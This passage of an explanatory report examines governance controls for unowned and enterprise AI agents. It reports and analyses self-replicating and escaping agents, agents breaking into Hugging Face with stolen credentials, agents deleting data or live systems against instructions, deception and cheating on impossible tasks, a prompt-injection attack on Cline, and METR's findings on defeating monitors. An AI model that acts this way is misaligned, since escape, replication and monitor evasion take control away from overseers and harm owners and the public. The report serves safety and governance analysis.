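# Unowned Internet Agents and Enterprise AI Agents: Can the Same Controls Cover Both?

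## What are unowned agents, enterprise agents and a shared mitigation layer?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and continue over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent can take an instruction such as "find me a cheaper insurer", open a browser, fill in forms and try another way if it hits an error. Most agents today work for a person or organisation. An *enterprise agent* is one that an organisation has authorised, gives access to its systems and can switch off. An *unowned agent* is one that is still running although no identifiable person or organisation controls it and is accountable for it.

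A company can restrict its own agents' permissions or shut them down, but neither step helps against an agent that nobody owns. Both kinds of agent need computing power, and most also need a model, money and accounts, which they usually get from outside services. Such a service is a *control point* if its operator can observe, limit or refuse the agents that depend on it. A *shared mitigation layer* would be a set of controls at common control points that reduces the risk from both kinds of agent.

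### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model reads and produces text. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop of planning, acting and observing. It passes the task to the model, turns the model's output into an action such as a web request, and feeds the result back as new input. The scaffold adds tools, such as a browser, and modules such as memory, which keeps notes from one step to the next. A harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, and that setting largely determines how much the agent does alone.

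These parts can be on different machines. Often the harness and the memory are on a laptop or a rented server, while the model runs in the data centre of a company that sells access to it. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and the agent needs it at every turn of the loop. Someone can therefore stop an agent either by ending the harness program or by refusing it inference. Refusing inference leaves the agent's files, passwords and money in place, and somebody can connect the same harness to another model.

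An agent of either kind might open a small online shop that sells hiking maps. The harness sends the instruction to a model provider, which runs the model and charges for inference. The model returns a plan and a first action, the harness carries out the action, and the exchange repeats, perhaps several hundred times before the shop opens. The provider can see the requests' text and the account that pays for them. The agent doesn't need a provider if it has hardware that can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

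The shop needs a server, which the agent rents from a cloud host. The agent's harness may move there too, so that it keeps running when the user closes the laptop. The host sees an account, a computing load and network traffic, but usually not what the software is for. Rent and inference cost money, and customers have to pay for their maps, so the agent also needs a payment system: a card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic key controls its funds and doesn't need an account in a verified name. Finally, the agent has to go through an identity system to open accounts or log in to existing ones. This system may require a phone number, a passport scan or a credential that a company's directory issues to its software.

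An enterprise agent gets all this through its organisation's contracts, so each service has a business customer it can call. An unowned agent would have to arrange its own access. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to model services that already accept cryptocurrency and to emerging cloud services that do the same. Some tasks use none of the four services. For example, no control point described here reaches an agent that sorts files on a laptop using an open-weight model on the same laptop.

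### Who can stop it, who pays and who answers for harm

For an enterprise agent, one organisation fills all three roles. Its administrators can revoke the agent's credentials, and its budget covers the running costs. If the agent does damage, a victim knows whom to pursue because, as Qu and colleagues note, the law does not recognise software as an independent legal actor and typically places liability on developers, deployers or operators.

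For an unowned agent, the three roles are empty or nearly so. A cloud host could still shut down the server, but it does not direct the agent and may not know it is there. The money comes from the agent's own earnings or from somebody who has not noticed the bill. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call such agents "principal-less" or "feral". They explain that when an owner dies or loses the keys, nobody monitors the agent, so nobody notices or corrects changes in its behaviour. The paper is openly speculative and centres on a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but its main observation does not depend on the fiction. The usual proposals for governing agents, such as oversight duties and liability, assume an owner who is still there and can be found.

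Because the definition says "identifiable", it counts an agent as unowned if it has no operator or if its operator is well hidden and nobody has identified them yet. The two cases look the same to a cloud host, since nobody replies to the abuse notice in either. They still differ in that the threat of prosecution may deter a hidden operator but has no effect when there is no operator.

An unowned agent also differs from a "rogue" one. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they left a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra,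 who says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blames lax security. Either way, the agents had an owner to hold responsible, because OpenAI had started them and was paying for them.

An agent that runs on the open internet is not necessarily unowned. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the rules that interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents; in the second, several organisations agree on a framework; and in the third, agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. A company's purchasing agent that negotiates with strangers' agents on the web is in the third tier, but it is still an enterprise agent.

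### Personal agents and other cases in between

Many agents fit neither definition. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to run on the user's own computer and act without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful with full access to the user's email, calendar, files and chat accounts. OpenClaw has a user who installed it and can stop it, but it has no security department, approval process or on-call administrator.

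Even an agent's owner can have limited control over it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent belonging to Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, began deleting her email in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. Messages from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

The same software can also have quite different relationships to an owner. Token Security, a cybersecurity firm, estimated that employees at 22% of its customers were using OpenClaw inside their organisations, according to Axios' *The autonomous world is arriving. No one is ready*. If the employer has not approved it, the agent has access to company systems but is not an enterprise agent. In January 2026, an attacker slipped hidden instructions to an AI coding assistant called Cline. The attack ended with OpenClaw on thousands of computers whose owners had never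 agreed to it, according to Krebs on Security. Those owners were supplying the electricity and the access, but could not switch the program off because they did not know about it.

Agents can look more independent than they are. In early 2026, some 1.5 million of them joined Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, where they founded a religion and debated their purpose. The security firm Wiz found an exposed database linking the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, and Axios noted that people still created and directed the agents. Each person had roughly 88 agents on average, which probably limited how closely they could watch them.

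Another example is iLands, a company whose platform lets customers start agents that look for paid work online. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an email in which one of these agents asks for money because every action uses up its budget of tokens, which are paid units of computing. A human customer pays for those tokens, though the email makes the agent sound self-supporting. Koebler (2026), in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, reports that after he asked about customers' disabled agents, the company's chief executive brought them back online. So at least two parties, the customer and the company, had some control over whether an agent ran.

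An agent named Kudzu had even fewer intermediaries between it and its creator, since by its own account it ran on a laptop. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an email and blog post in which Kudzu reported that its creator had spent $147.17 on computing and that it had earned nothing. These figures are self-reported, so they deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the many iLands emails that report no sales.

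### Self-sovereign agents

The clearest case of an unowned agent would be one that funds itself. Qu and colleagues call this a *self-sovereign agent*, which needs no continuing human participation and has four properties. Operational independence means it performs tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it acquires and spends enough to keep running without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself across different infrastructure, so no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

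The paper arranges these properties into four levels, each of which removes a way of stopping the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and earn at least what it costs to run | The host shuts down its server, or a service closes its account |
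| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Operators remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy in response to countermeasures | No single operator can |

At level 2, the sponsor can no longer stop the agent, but the services it depends on still can. An agent with plenty of money still stops if its only server shuts down. At level 3, the agent's line of copies survives when λ<sub>spawn</sub>, the rate at which working copies appear, exceeds λ<sub>takedown</sub>, the rate at which operators remove them. A single cloud host may then remove every copy on its own servers and change little, because the new copies are on other hosts.

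A self-sovereign agent can still have an owner of sorts. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for copies of an agent. Each copy may keep its own wallet, all copies may draw on one wallet that the developer set up, or each may keep what it needs and pass part of the surplus to the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off the agents' funding by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-sovereign agents to use arrangements that pay the developer, so these agents may well have somebody who profits from them and whom an investigator could trace.

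An agent can also be unowned without earning money. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gives Ortutay the example of an agent that gets itself onto someone else's hardware, where "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there".

### How far Truth Terminal and Spore.fun got

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created in 2024 by the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey, is often cited as an AI that made itself rich. It runs on an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes it as having "limited autonomy" to post on X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and supporters of a cryptocurrency called $GOAT then sent it large gifts. By early 2025 its holdings had peaked at either about $50 million or more than $66 million; *An AI became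 a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) gives both figures.

Walker reports that Truth Terminal cannot post without Ayrey's input. Ayrey looks through its possible replies, steers it away from the worst ones and approves the rest, and he did the same with the post that endorsed $GOAT. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that the bot ran its account autonomously and issued the currency itself. Walker, drawing on interviews with Ayrey, contradicts both claims and reports that an anonymous stranger launched $GOAT. Ayrey has set up a non-profit to own the bot's wallets until the law lets AI systems own property. On the scale above, Truth Terminal belongs at level 1 because it did not control its money, even though it had far more than level 2 requires.

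Marvin Tong and the team of Phala Network, which rents out decentralised computing, launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in breeding agents. Each agent ran in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The agent created its own X login, issued a cryptocurrency token and was to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the agent produced offspring with altered settings. If the token did not reach that value in the set time, the agent was programmed to shut itself down.

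Hu and Rong count thirteen descendants of the original Spore.fun agent: two in the second generation, then six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen were gone and only the original agent remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had attacked the launches of new tokens by buying up the supply in the first moments, and the developers had to write patches to keep the agents reproducing. Spore.fun therefore had working pieces of levels 2 and 3 (its own funds, paid computing, automatic reproduction), but its copies died out and its developers kept a kill switch that could end it at any time. Qu and colleagues add that such projects mostly depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke currencies.

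As of early December 2026, no fully unowned agent has been confirmed. Qu and colleagues wrote in April of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, and the experts Ortutay interviewed in September discussed an agent that nobody can turn off as a future possibility. One of them, John Thickstun of Cornell University, thought it was unlikely to happen soon because today's most capable models need huge data centres. That argument holds for the most capable models but is weaker for less capable ones. Truth Terminal, for example, attracted its fortune with a model that fits on a few graphics processors.

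The lack of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agents are hard to identify from outside. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* reports that of the 30 prominent agents MIT researchers examined for the 2025 AI Agent Index, 21 do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website could check. These are commercial and open-source products with known makers, and an agent with no maker to ask would be even harder to confirm.

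### Four questions for every control

Whether a control at one of these services reaches a given kind of agent depends on four things.

The first is *dependence*, or whether the agent needs the service. An agent that calls a commercial model at every step depends completely on that model's provider, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware does not depend on a model provider at all.

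*Recognition* is the operator's ability to tell a harmful agent from ordinary use. The operator needs some observable sign of harm, not just evidence that a customer is an agent, because most agents are harmless and a host that removed them all would lose a good part of its business. What operators can observe differs greatly across the four services.

*Power to act* means the operator can and will intervene without an owner's help. A provider that notices an enterprise agent doing something odd can call the customer. With an unowned agent there is no one to call, so the operator needs the technical means, the legal right and a reason to cut off a paying account on its own judgement.

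The last is *substitution*, meaning what the agent can switch to when a service refuses it. A refusal that delays the agent by ten minutes is a minor obstacle. If the only replacement is slower, more expensive or less capable, the refusal may limit the agent without stopping it.

Together the answers determine a control's *coverage*, the share of harmful agents of one kind that it stops or holds back. In an invented example, 80 of 100 harmful agents need a service. Its operator recognises 40 of them and cuts off 36, but 18 of those find an adequate replacement. The other 18 are stopped or held back, so coverage is 18%, even though the operator could truthfully report cutting off 90% of the harmful agents it recognised. Coverage must be calculated separately for unowned and enterprise agents, and a control is shared only if it passes for both.

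X's rules, as Hu and Rong describe them, show that a control can be strong without covering both unowned and enterprise agents. Spore.fun's agents depended on X because attention there moved the price of their tokens. It was less certain that X would recognize them as agents, since the original agent posted 17,214 times between January and April 2025, or about 140 times a day, far below the limit of 2,400. X had ample power to act, since it can suspend accounts it judges inauthentic and requires a verified phone number from those that use its developer interface. Moving to another platform would have been hard because the buyers were all on X. An insurer's claims-processing agent does not need an X account, so suspending one would not slow it down.

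## Why might the two kinds of agent need separate controls?

If an insurer's claims agent starts approving bad claims, the insurer can revoke its access to the payments database within minutes. An unowned agent has no owner who can do that, and its cloud host never agreed to supervise it. The case for separate controls starts from this difference.

### Where the owner's reach ends

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, give the most detailed account of how far an owner's control extends. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, they identify who can apply which controls for each of their three tiers.

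Under *singular governance*, the organisation can act alone because it runs every agent. Suppose a company's help-desk agent isn't allowed to create administrator accounts but asks another of the company's agents that is allowed to create one. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, because the second agent uses its authority to carry out a request that nobody approved. The company can require the second agent to check for authorisation before every privileged action. It can also give each agent an expiry date, or ensure that shutting down an agent also shuts down all the agents it has started.

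Under *federated governance*, each organisation in the shared framework controls only its own agents. Walmart, for example, uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers. The suppliers' negotiators are still human, but if a supplier brought its own agent, Walmart could not inspect it or switch it off. Walmart would have to rely on a contract setting out obligations and liability, or on whoever runs the shared platform. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

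In *open environments*, a company can still restrict its own agent, for instance by giving it a narrow task and a spending limit and by treating every other agent as possibly hostile. But the company has no authority over those other agents. If a corrupted tool spreads through a public registry that thousands of agents use, several platforms may have to act together to stop it. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the platform operators together, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a halt.

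Control shifts away from the owner when the people who know what an agent is doing are not the people with the authority to stop it. Inside one company, those who can read an agent's logs usually also have the right to stop it. In an open environment, a company may notice a stranger's agent behaving badly but have no right to interfere, while the host that could interfere has noticed nothing. The extreme case is *rogue replication*, the report's term for an agent copying itself, obtaining computing power and evading shutdown. The original owner must rely mostly on precautions, such as capping the agent's spending or choosing a less capable model in the first place. Reid and colleagues place this failure "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address".

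This is good evidence that owner-side controls have limits, but weaker evidence on whether outside controls must differ for the two kinds of agent. In an open environment, a company's purchasing agent relies on public registries and platforms that an unowned agent may also use. The report also assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in every interaction, so it covers unowned agents mainly as unknown agents that a company's agent might encounter.

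### An agent that escapes and an agent that stays

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (the analysis of information that anyone can lawfully obtain). They then described two ways that people could lose control of an AI agent and applied the Diamond Model to each. Security analysts use this template to describe an attacker's identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims.

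In their invented scenario, a "power-seeking agent" inside an AI laboratory acts to avoid modification after a routine update and escapes from its developer. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses compromised credentials to copy itself to outside servers. It later buys more computing power with cryptocurrency earned by reporting software flaws. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

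In the "institutional compromise" scenario, the agent stays inside the organisation that deployed it. A defence ministry gives an agent access to inventories, transport and purchasing so that it can manage military supplies. The agent pursues its efficiency targets so aggressively that it begins rerouting supplies and making purchases that commanders did not intend. When they ask about a decision, it gives a plausible justification. After six months, the ministry depends on arrangements it did not choose, and it discovers the problem only when a disruption during fighting leaves forward positions short of supplies.

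| | Escaped agent | Authorised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has to obtain computing, money and accounts | Already has access to its institution's systems |
| Traces | Cloud use, network connections, payments | Internal logs; gradual changes in purchasing and budgets |
| Victims | Its developer, then hosts, financial services and the public | The institution that deployed it, then suppliers and the public |
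| Detection | Someone notices resources it should not have | Someone judges that permitted decisions no longer serve the institution |

An authorised agent leaves little for an outsider to see because it has valid credentials and its institution pays the bills, so it does not need to acquire anything. The detailed record of its actions is in the institution's logs, and some model providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs. Bollinger and colleagues describe an enterprise agent in the cloud as "almost entirely opaque" to an outside investigator. The exceptions they list, such as an exposed log file or a badly configured dashboard, depend on the institution making another mistake.

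Some effects eventually appear in public records. A ministry might start buying from fewer suppliers, or its contracts might gradually expand what the agent is allowed to do. But a change of minister could produce the same pattern, so an investigator would need to know what the ministry had intended. The ministry is also both the operator and the main victim, so the only party in a position to report the problem may not know about it. Even if it does, it may keep quiet, and Reid and colleagues expect worries about reputation to keep many such failures private.

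The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, shows what outsiders can find and what they are likely to miss. Its researchers examined more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly. They found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. Bollinger and colleagues treat these incidents, which include AI systems ignoring instructions and deceiving users, as early signs of institutional compromise. Each case came to light because a user shared a transcript, which a defence official would rarely be free to do.

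The two threats are less distinct than they appear in the table. An escaped agent's computing use can look much like other automated traffic, and an agent running an open-weight model on local hardware may leave almost no external trace. One security engineer told the researchers that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded". Both scenarios are hypothetical, although the paper treats institutional compromise as the nearer risk because today's agents already have the capabilities it requires.

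A bigger problem with using this comparison to argue for separate controls is that Bollinger and colleagues mainly ask what an investigator can find from open sources, and a cloud host or software vendor sees more than that. For example, a vendor that supplies the same agent to hundreds of companies may notice a fault across all of them that no single customer could detect. An agent that the public can't see can therefore still be partly visible at a control point.

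### The December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services

A real and much smaller case of an authorised agent harming its own institution occurred in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account.

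Amazon disputes the explanation. It attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that AI tools had contributed to a second outage, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later said that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

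Both accounts of the outage point to excessive permissions, so the choice of controls depends little on whether the engineer or the agent was to blame. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. A separate role for Kiro, without the right to delete a live environment, would have blocked the deletion even if the engineer had been careless. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents in general have their own identity and permissions rather than borrow a person's.

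An approval gate, which holds an action until somebody confirms it, could also have worked. Kiro prompts for authorisation by default, but Amazon's published replies don't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompt off. Either way, approval by the engineer who wants the problem fixed is a weak check. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need that approval in this case. A colleague who saw that the proposed fix began with deleting a live system would have had a good chance of stopping it.

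AWS afterwards required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that AWS had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

Amazon went further in March 2026, after a series of problems with its website. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. AI's role in those problems is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that someone later removed the reference. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

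Approval gates can overload reviewers, since agents can propose changes faster than people can review them. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a constant stream of requests begin to approve them by reflex. They suggest limiting how many requests each person handles, letting automatic rules deal with minor, reversible actions, and adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. All of these measures need someone who knows which of the company's systems matter most.

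An outside service has no such knowledge. Suppose Kiro had made the same mistake at an ordinary company that rents its servers. The cloud host would have received a request with valid credentials to delete something the customer owned. Engineers delete and rebuild test systems all the time, so a host that refused such requests would be hard to work with. The model provider would have seen a software problem and a plan to fix it, possibly without any sign that the system was live. An identity system would have correctly confirmed that the role belonged to the company, and no payment system would have been involved.

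The agent would have depended on outside services, and their operators would have had the power to stop it. But they would have failed the recognition question, because nothing they could observe distinguished this deletion from a harmless one. In the real case, Amazon was both the cloud operator and the owner, and the outage still happened. A host can offer a lock that prevents accidental deletion, but the customer has to decide which systems to lock, so the lock is an owner-side control even though the host supplies it.

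The outage is evidence for separate controls for failures in which an agent uses valid permissions to damage its owner's property. Not every enterprise failure is of this type. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials in July 2026, Hugging Face had an obvious reason to refuse them, whoever owned them.

### Whom the law can hold responsible

Rules for companies that use agents rely on an owner, much as permissions and approval gates do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for such companies on 22 January 2026. It advises them to limit each agent's autonomy and access to tools and data, and to define when a person must approve an action, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for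 Agentic AI* (2026), emphasises that "humans are ultimately accountable".

Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the technology lawyer Chan explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA has since added guidance and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates that revision to 20 May, and the current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is version 1.5.

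This kind of accountability works through incentives. A company that expects to pay for the harm its agent causes has a reason to spend money on narrower permissions and better review, and it can introduce both because it controls the agent. Victims also don't have to work out what went wrong inside the company. Amazon was responsible for both the engineer and Kiro, so a victim of the AWS outage wouldn't need to show which of them caused it.

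Without a deploying organisation, that chain has no starting point, because no one receives the duty and so no one has a reason to install the controls. The law cannot simply put the agent in the company's place either. Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, and they leave it to lawmakers to decide the legal status of agents that have no accountable principal. The liability argument for separate controls is therefore that rules addressed to deploying organisations will miss unowned agents, however strict those rules become.

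One objection is that if an agent has no owner, a court or regulator could instead pursue the people who developed its model and software, whoever hosts it, or anyone profiting from it.

For developers, the reply works best soon after an agent escapes. Bollinger and colleagues note that even an escaped agent has a "lineage", which includes the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment it escaped from. Investigators can trace that history at first, but this becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. Even if they find the developer, it may be unable to stop the agent. For example, a company that released an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

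There may also be several developers to hold responsible. One survey that Bollinger and colleagues cite found 8,608 collections of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safety training, with a combined 43.1 million downloads. The original models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests, and the modified ones with 80%. If an agent used one of these models to commit fraud, a victim might blame the company that trained the model, the person who weakened its safety training or the person who wrote the agent's harness. The jump in compliance is a good reason to blame the person who weakened the safety training, but that person may be anonymous.

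Hosts are easier to find and can shut down a server, but a duty to refuse service is very different from a duty to supervise an agent from the start. A host did not choose the agent's task and may see nothing wrong until a complaint arrives. If the law made hosts pay for any harm their customers' software caused, they would have a reason to turn away many harmless customers. If hosts were liable only after a warning, an agent that can copy itself would have time to move.

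The reply is strongest when somebody takes the profits, as Qu and colleagues expect the developers of the first self-sovereign agents to do. The threat of losing that money might deter a developer much as liability deters a company. This approach fails if the agent keeps everything it earns, or if it runs unnoticed on someone else's hardware, because the person paying for it is then a victim. Some beneficiaries also lack control over the agent. For example, people who bought the tokens of Spore.fun's agents could profit if the price rose, but the project's developers held the kill switch.

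People can therefore sometimes be answerable for an unowned agent. They may be able to compensate a victim, cut off a service or give up their profits. But unless they also control the agent's software, they cannot narrow its permissions or add an approval step before its next action.

### Different failures, possibly the same services

A company may catch a dishonest accountant through audits and keep out a burglar with a stolen chequebook by fitting better locks. Both still need to get money out through the company's bank. If the bank holds unusually large transfers until a director confirms them, it may stop either one without knowing which it is dealing with, but the company still needs its audits and locks.

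The case for separate controls has the same limit. It shows that owner-side controls do not reach unowned agents, and that companies need those controls whatever outside services do. But it would rule out a control that covers both kinds of agent only if every control had to work through the party responsible for the agent, or if every control depended on someone recognising the particular failure. A limit on how much computing any one account can use does not depend on the responsible party or on anyone recognising the failure.

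Reid and colleagues recommend caps on resources and on the number of running agents for two different problems: a company's leftover agents, which keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, and rogue replication on the open internet. In their account, the deploying organisation or its platform sets these caps in advance, so they would not constrain an agent that never had an owner. An outside provider could impose a similar cap on every account, but it would have to be low enough to restrain a harmful agent and high enough for an ordinary business to do its work.

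An agent can also change from one kind of problem into another. Bollinger and colleagues note that an authorised agent that starts acquiring outside resources without permission begins to leave the same external traces as an escaped one.

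## Can an enterprise agent become an unowned one?

An enterprise agent would become unowned if its organisation lost control of it and stopped answering for it. That could begin when the person responsible for the agent leaves, when the agent goes beyond what its organisation allowed, or when an outsider takes it over. All three have happened, but no confirmed case has ended with an unowned agent.

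### When the responsible person leaves

Suppose a finance analyst builds an agent that matches invoices to payments every night, then takes a job elsewhere. The agent keeps running because its credentials and budget belong to the company. It is now an *orphaned agent*, an agent inside an organisation with no one responsible for it, either because the responsible person left or because there never was one. Microsoft calls such agents "ownerless".

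The agent might match invoices correctly for years. But if the company changes its accounting software and the agent starts approving duplicates, nobody who knows what it should do will be checking its work. The agent also keeps all the permissions it had when the analyst left, so a thief who obtains its credentials gets the same access through an account that nobody is watching.

Microsoft addresses this by assigning a person to each agent from the start. Entra Agent ID, part of the Entra software that companies use to manage logins, gives an agent its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, anyone creating such an identity must name a sponsor, a human who is accountable for the agent's access and for how long it stays in use. Separate owners, who are technical administrators, manage the agent's credentials and settings. A sponsor can decide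 that the company no longer needs an agent but has no technical access to it.

The sponsor, who answers for an agent, may therefore be unable to switch it off. The sponsor could ask an owner to do it, but Simform, a software consultancy, says that owners are optional and that a new agent's sponsor is, by default, whoever made it. In the invoice example, the analyst might be the only person on record. The company's administrators could still disable the agent, but they would need a reason to look at it.

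Companies can prepare for a sponsor's departure with lifecycle workflows, automated routines that run when an employee changes jobs or leaves. Microsoft offers one task that emails the agent's other sponsors and another that transfers sponsorship to the departing person's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows, agents "silently transfer" to somebody else. That person would become accountable for an agent they may never have heard of. Simform concludes instead that sponsorship moves only through a workflow, and in that case the directory would still name the person who left. Under either account, a fault in the invoice agent would probably go unnoticed.

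The problem predates these rules. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) told users of SharePoint, its document-sharing service, that an agent on a site's approved list would stay active after its maker left. Microsoft also explains that when an agent is deleted, its user account stays in the directory until an administrator removes it by hand. The account can't log in, but the directory does not show it as disabled.

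Leftovers like these are one reason to be careful with surveys that count ownerless agents. An outdated name in a directory does not show that the agent still runs or that nobody could stop it. A vendor that sells software for finding ownerless agents also benefits from a high count.

The sponsor rule also leaves out agents that don't have their own identity. When an agent borrows its user's login, as Kiro did at Amazon, the company has no separate agent identity to assign a sponsor to.

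Even so, an orphaned agent still has an owner, because the company pays for it, can disable it and is liable for what it does. To become unowned, the agent would have to outlast the company as well. Usually it wouldn't, because a failed company stops paying the host, which then closes the account. An insolvency administrator would also take over the company's contracts and the agent.

Hu and Fangting's speculative case, in which an agent's owner dies or loses the keys, is more plausible when the owner is an individual rather than a company. A freelancer might die with an agent running on a rented server, leaving relatives who don't know it exists. The agent would run until the bank closed the card that paid for the server, or longer if it had its own cryptocurrency and a host that accepted cryptocurrency. To keep running without the company, the invoice agent would need its own money, and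 a host and model that didn't depend on the company, and it has none of these.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

An agent might also escape the control of an owner that still exists. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

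Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write out before acting. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence, and grouped the findings under *means* (which harmful actions the agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

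On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required stealth, strategic judgement or predicting an opponent's moves. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

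The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, which corresponds to those notes, so METR thought current models would find them very hard to defeat.

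METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

This is the best available evidence on the question, although the companies had some influence over it. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, and each could redact its own unpublished information. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. These limits probably affect the details more than the main finding, which METR stands by and the companies could not veto.

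### The attack on Hugging Face

Four months after METR's assessment window, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent has to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag, from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

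ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. This unintentionally left many agents with impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

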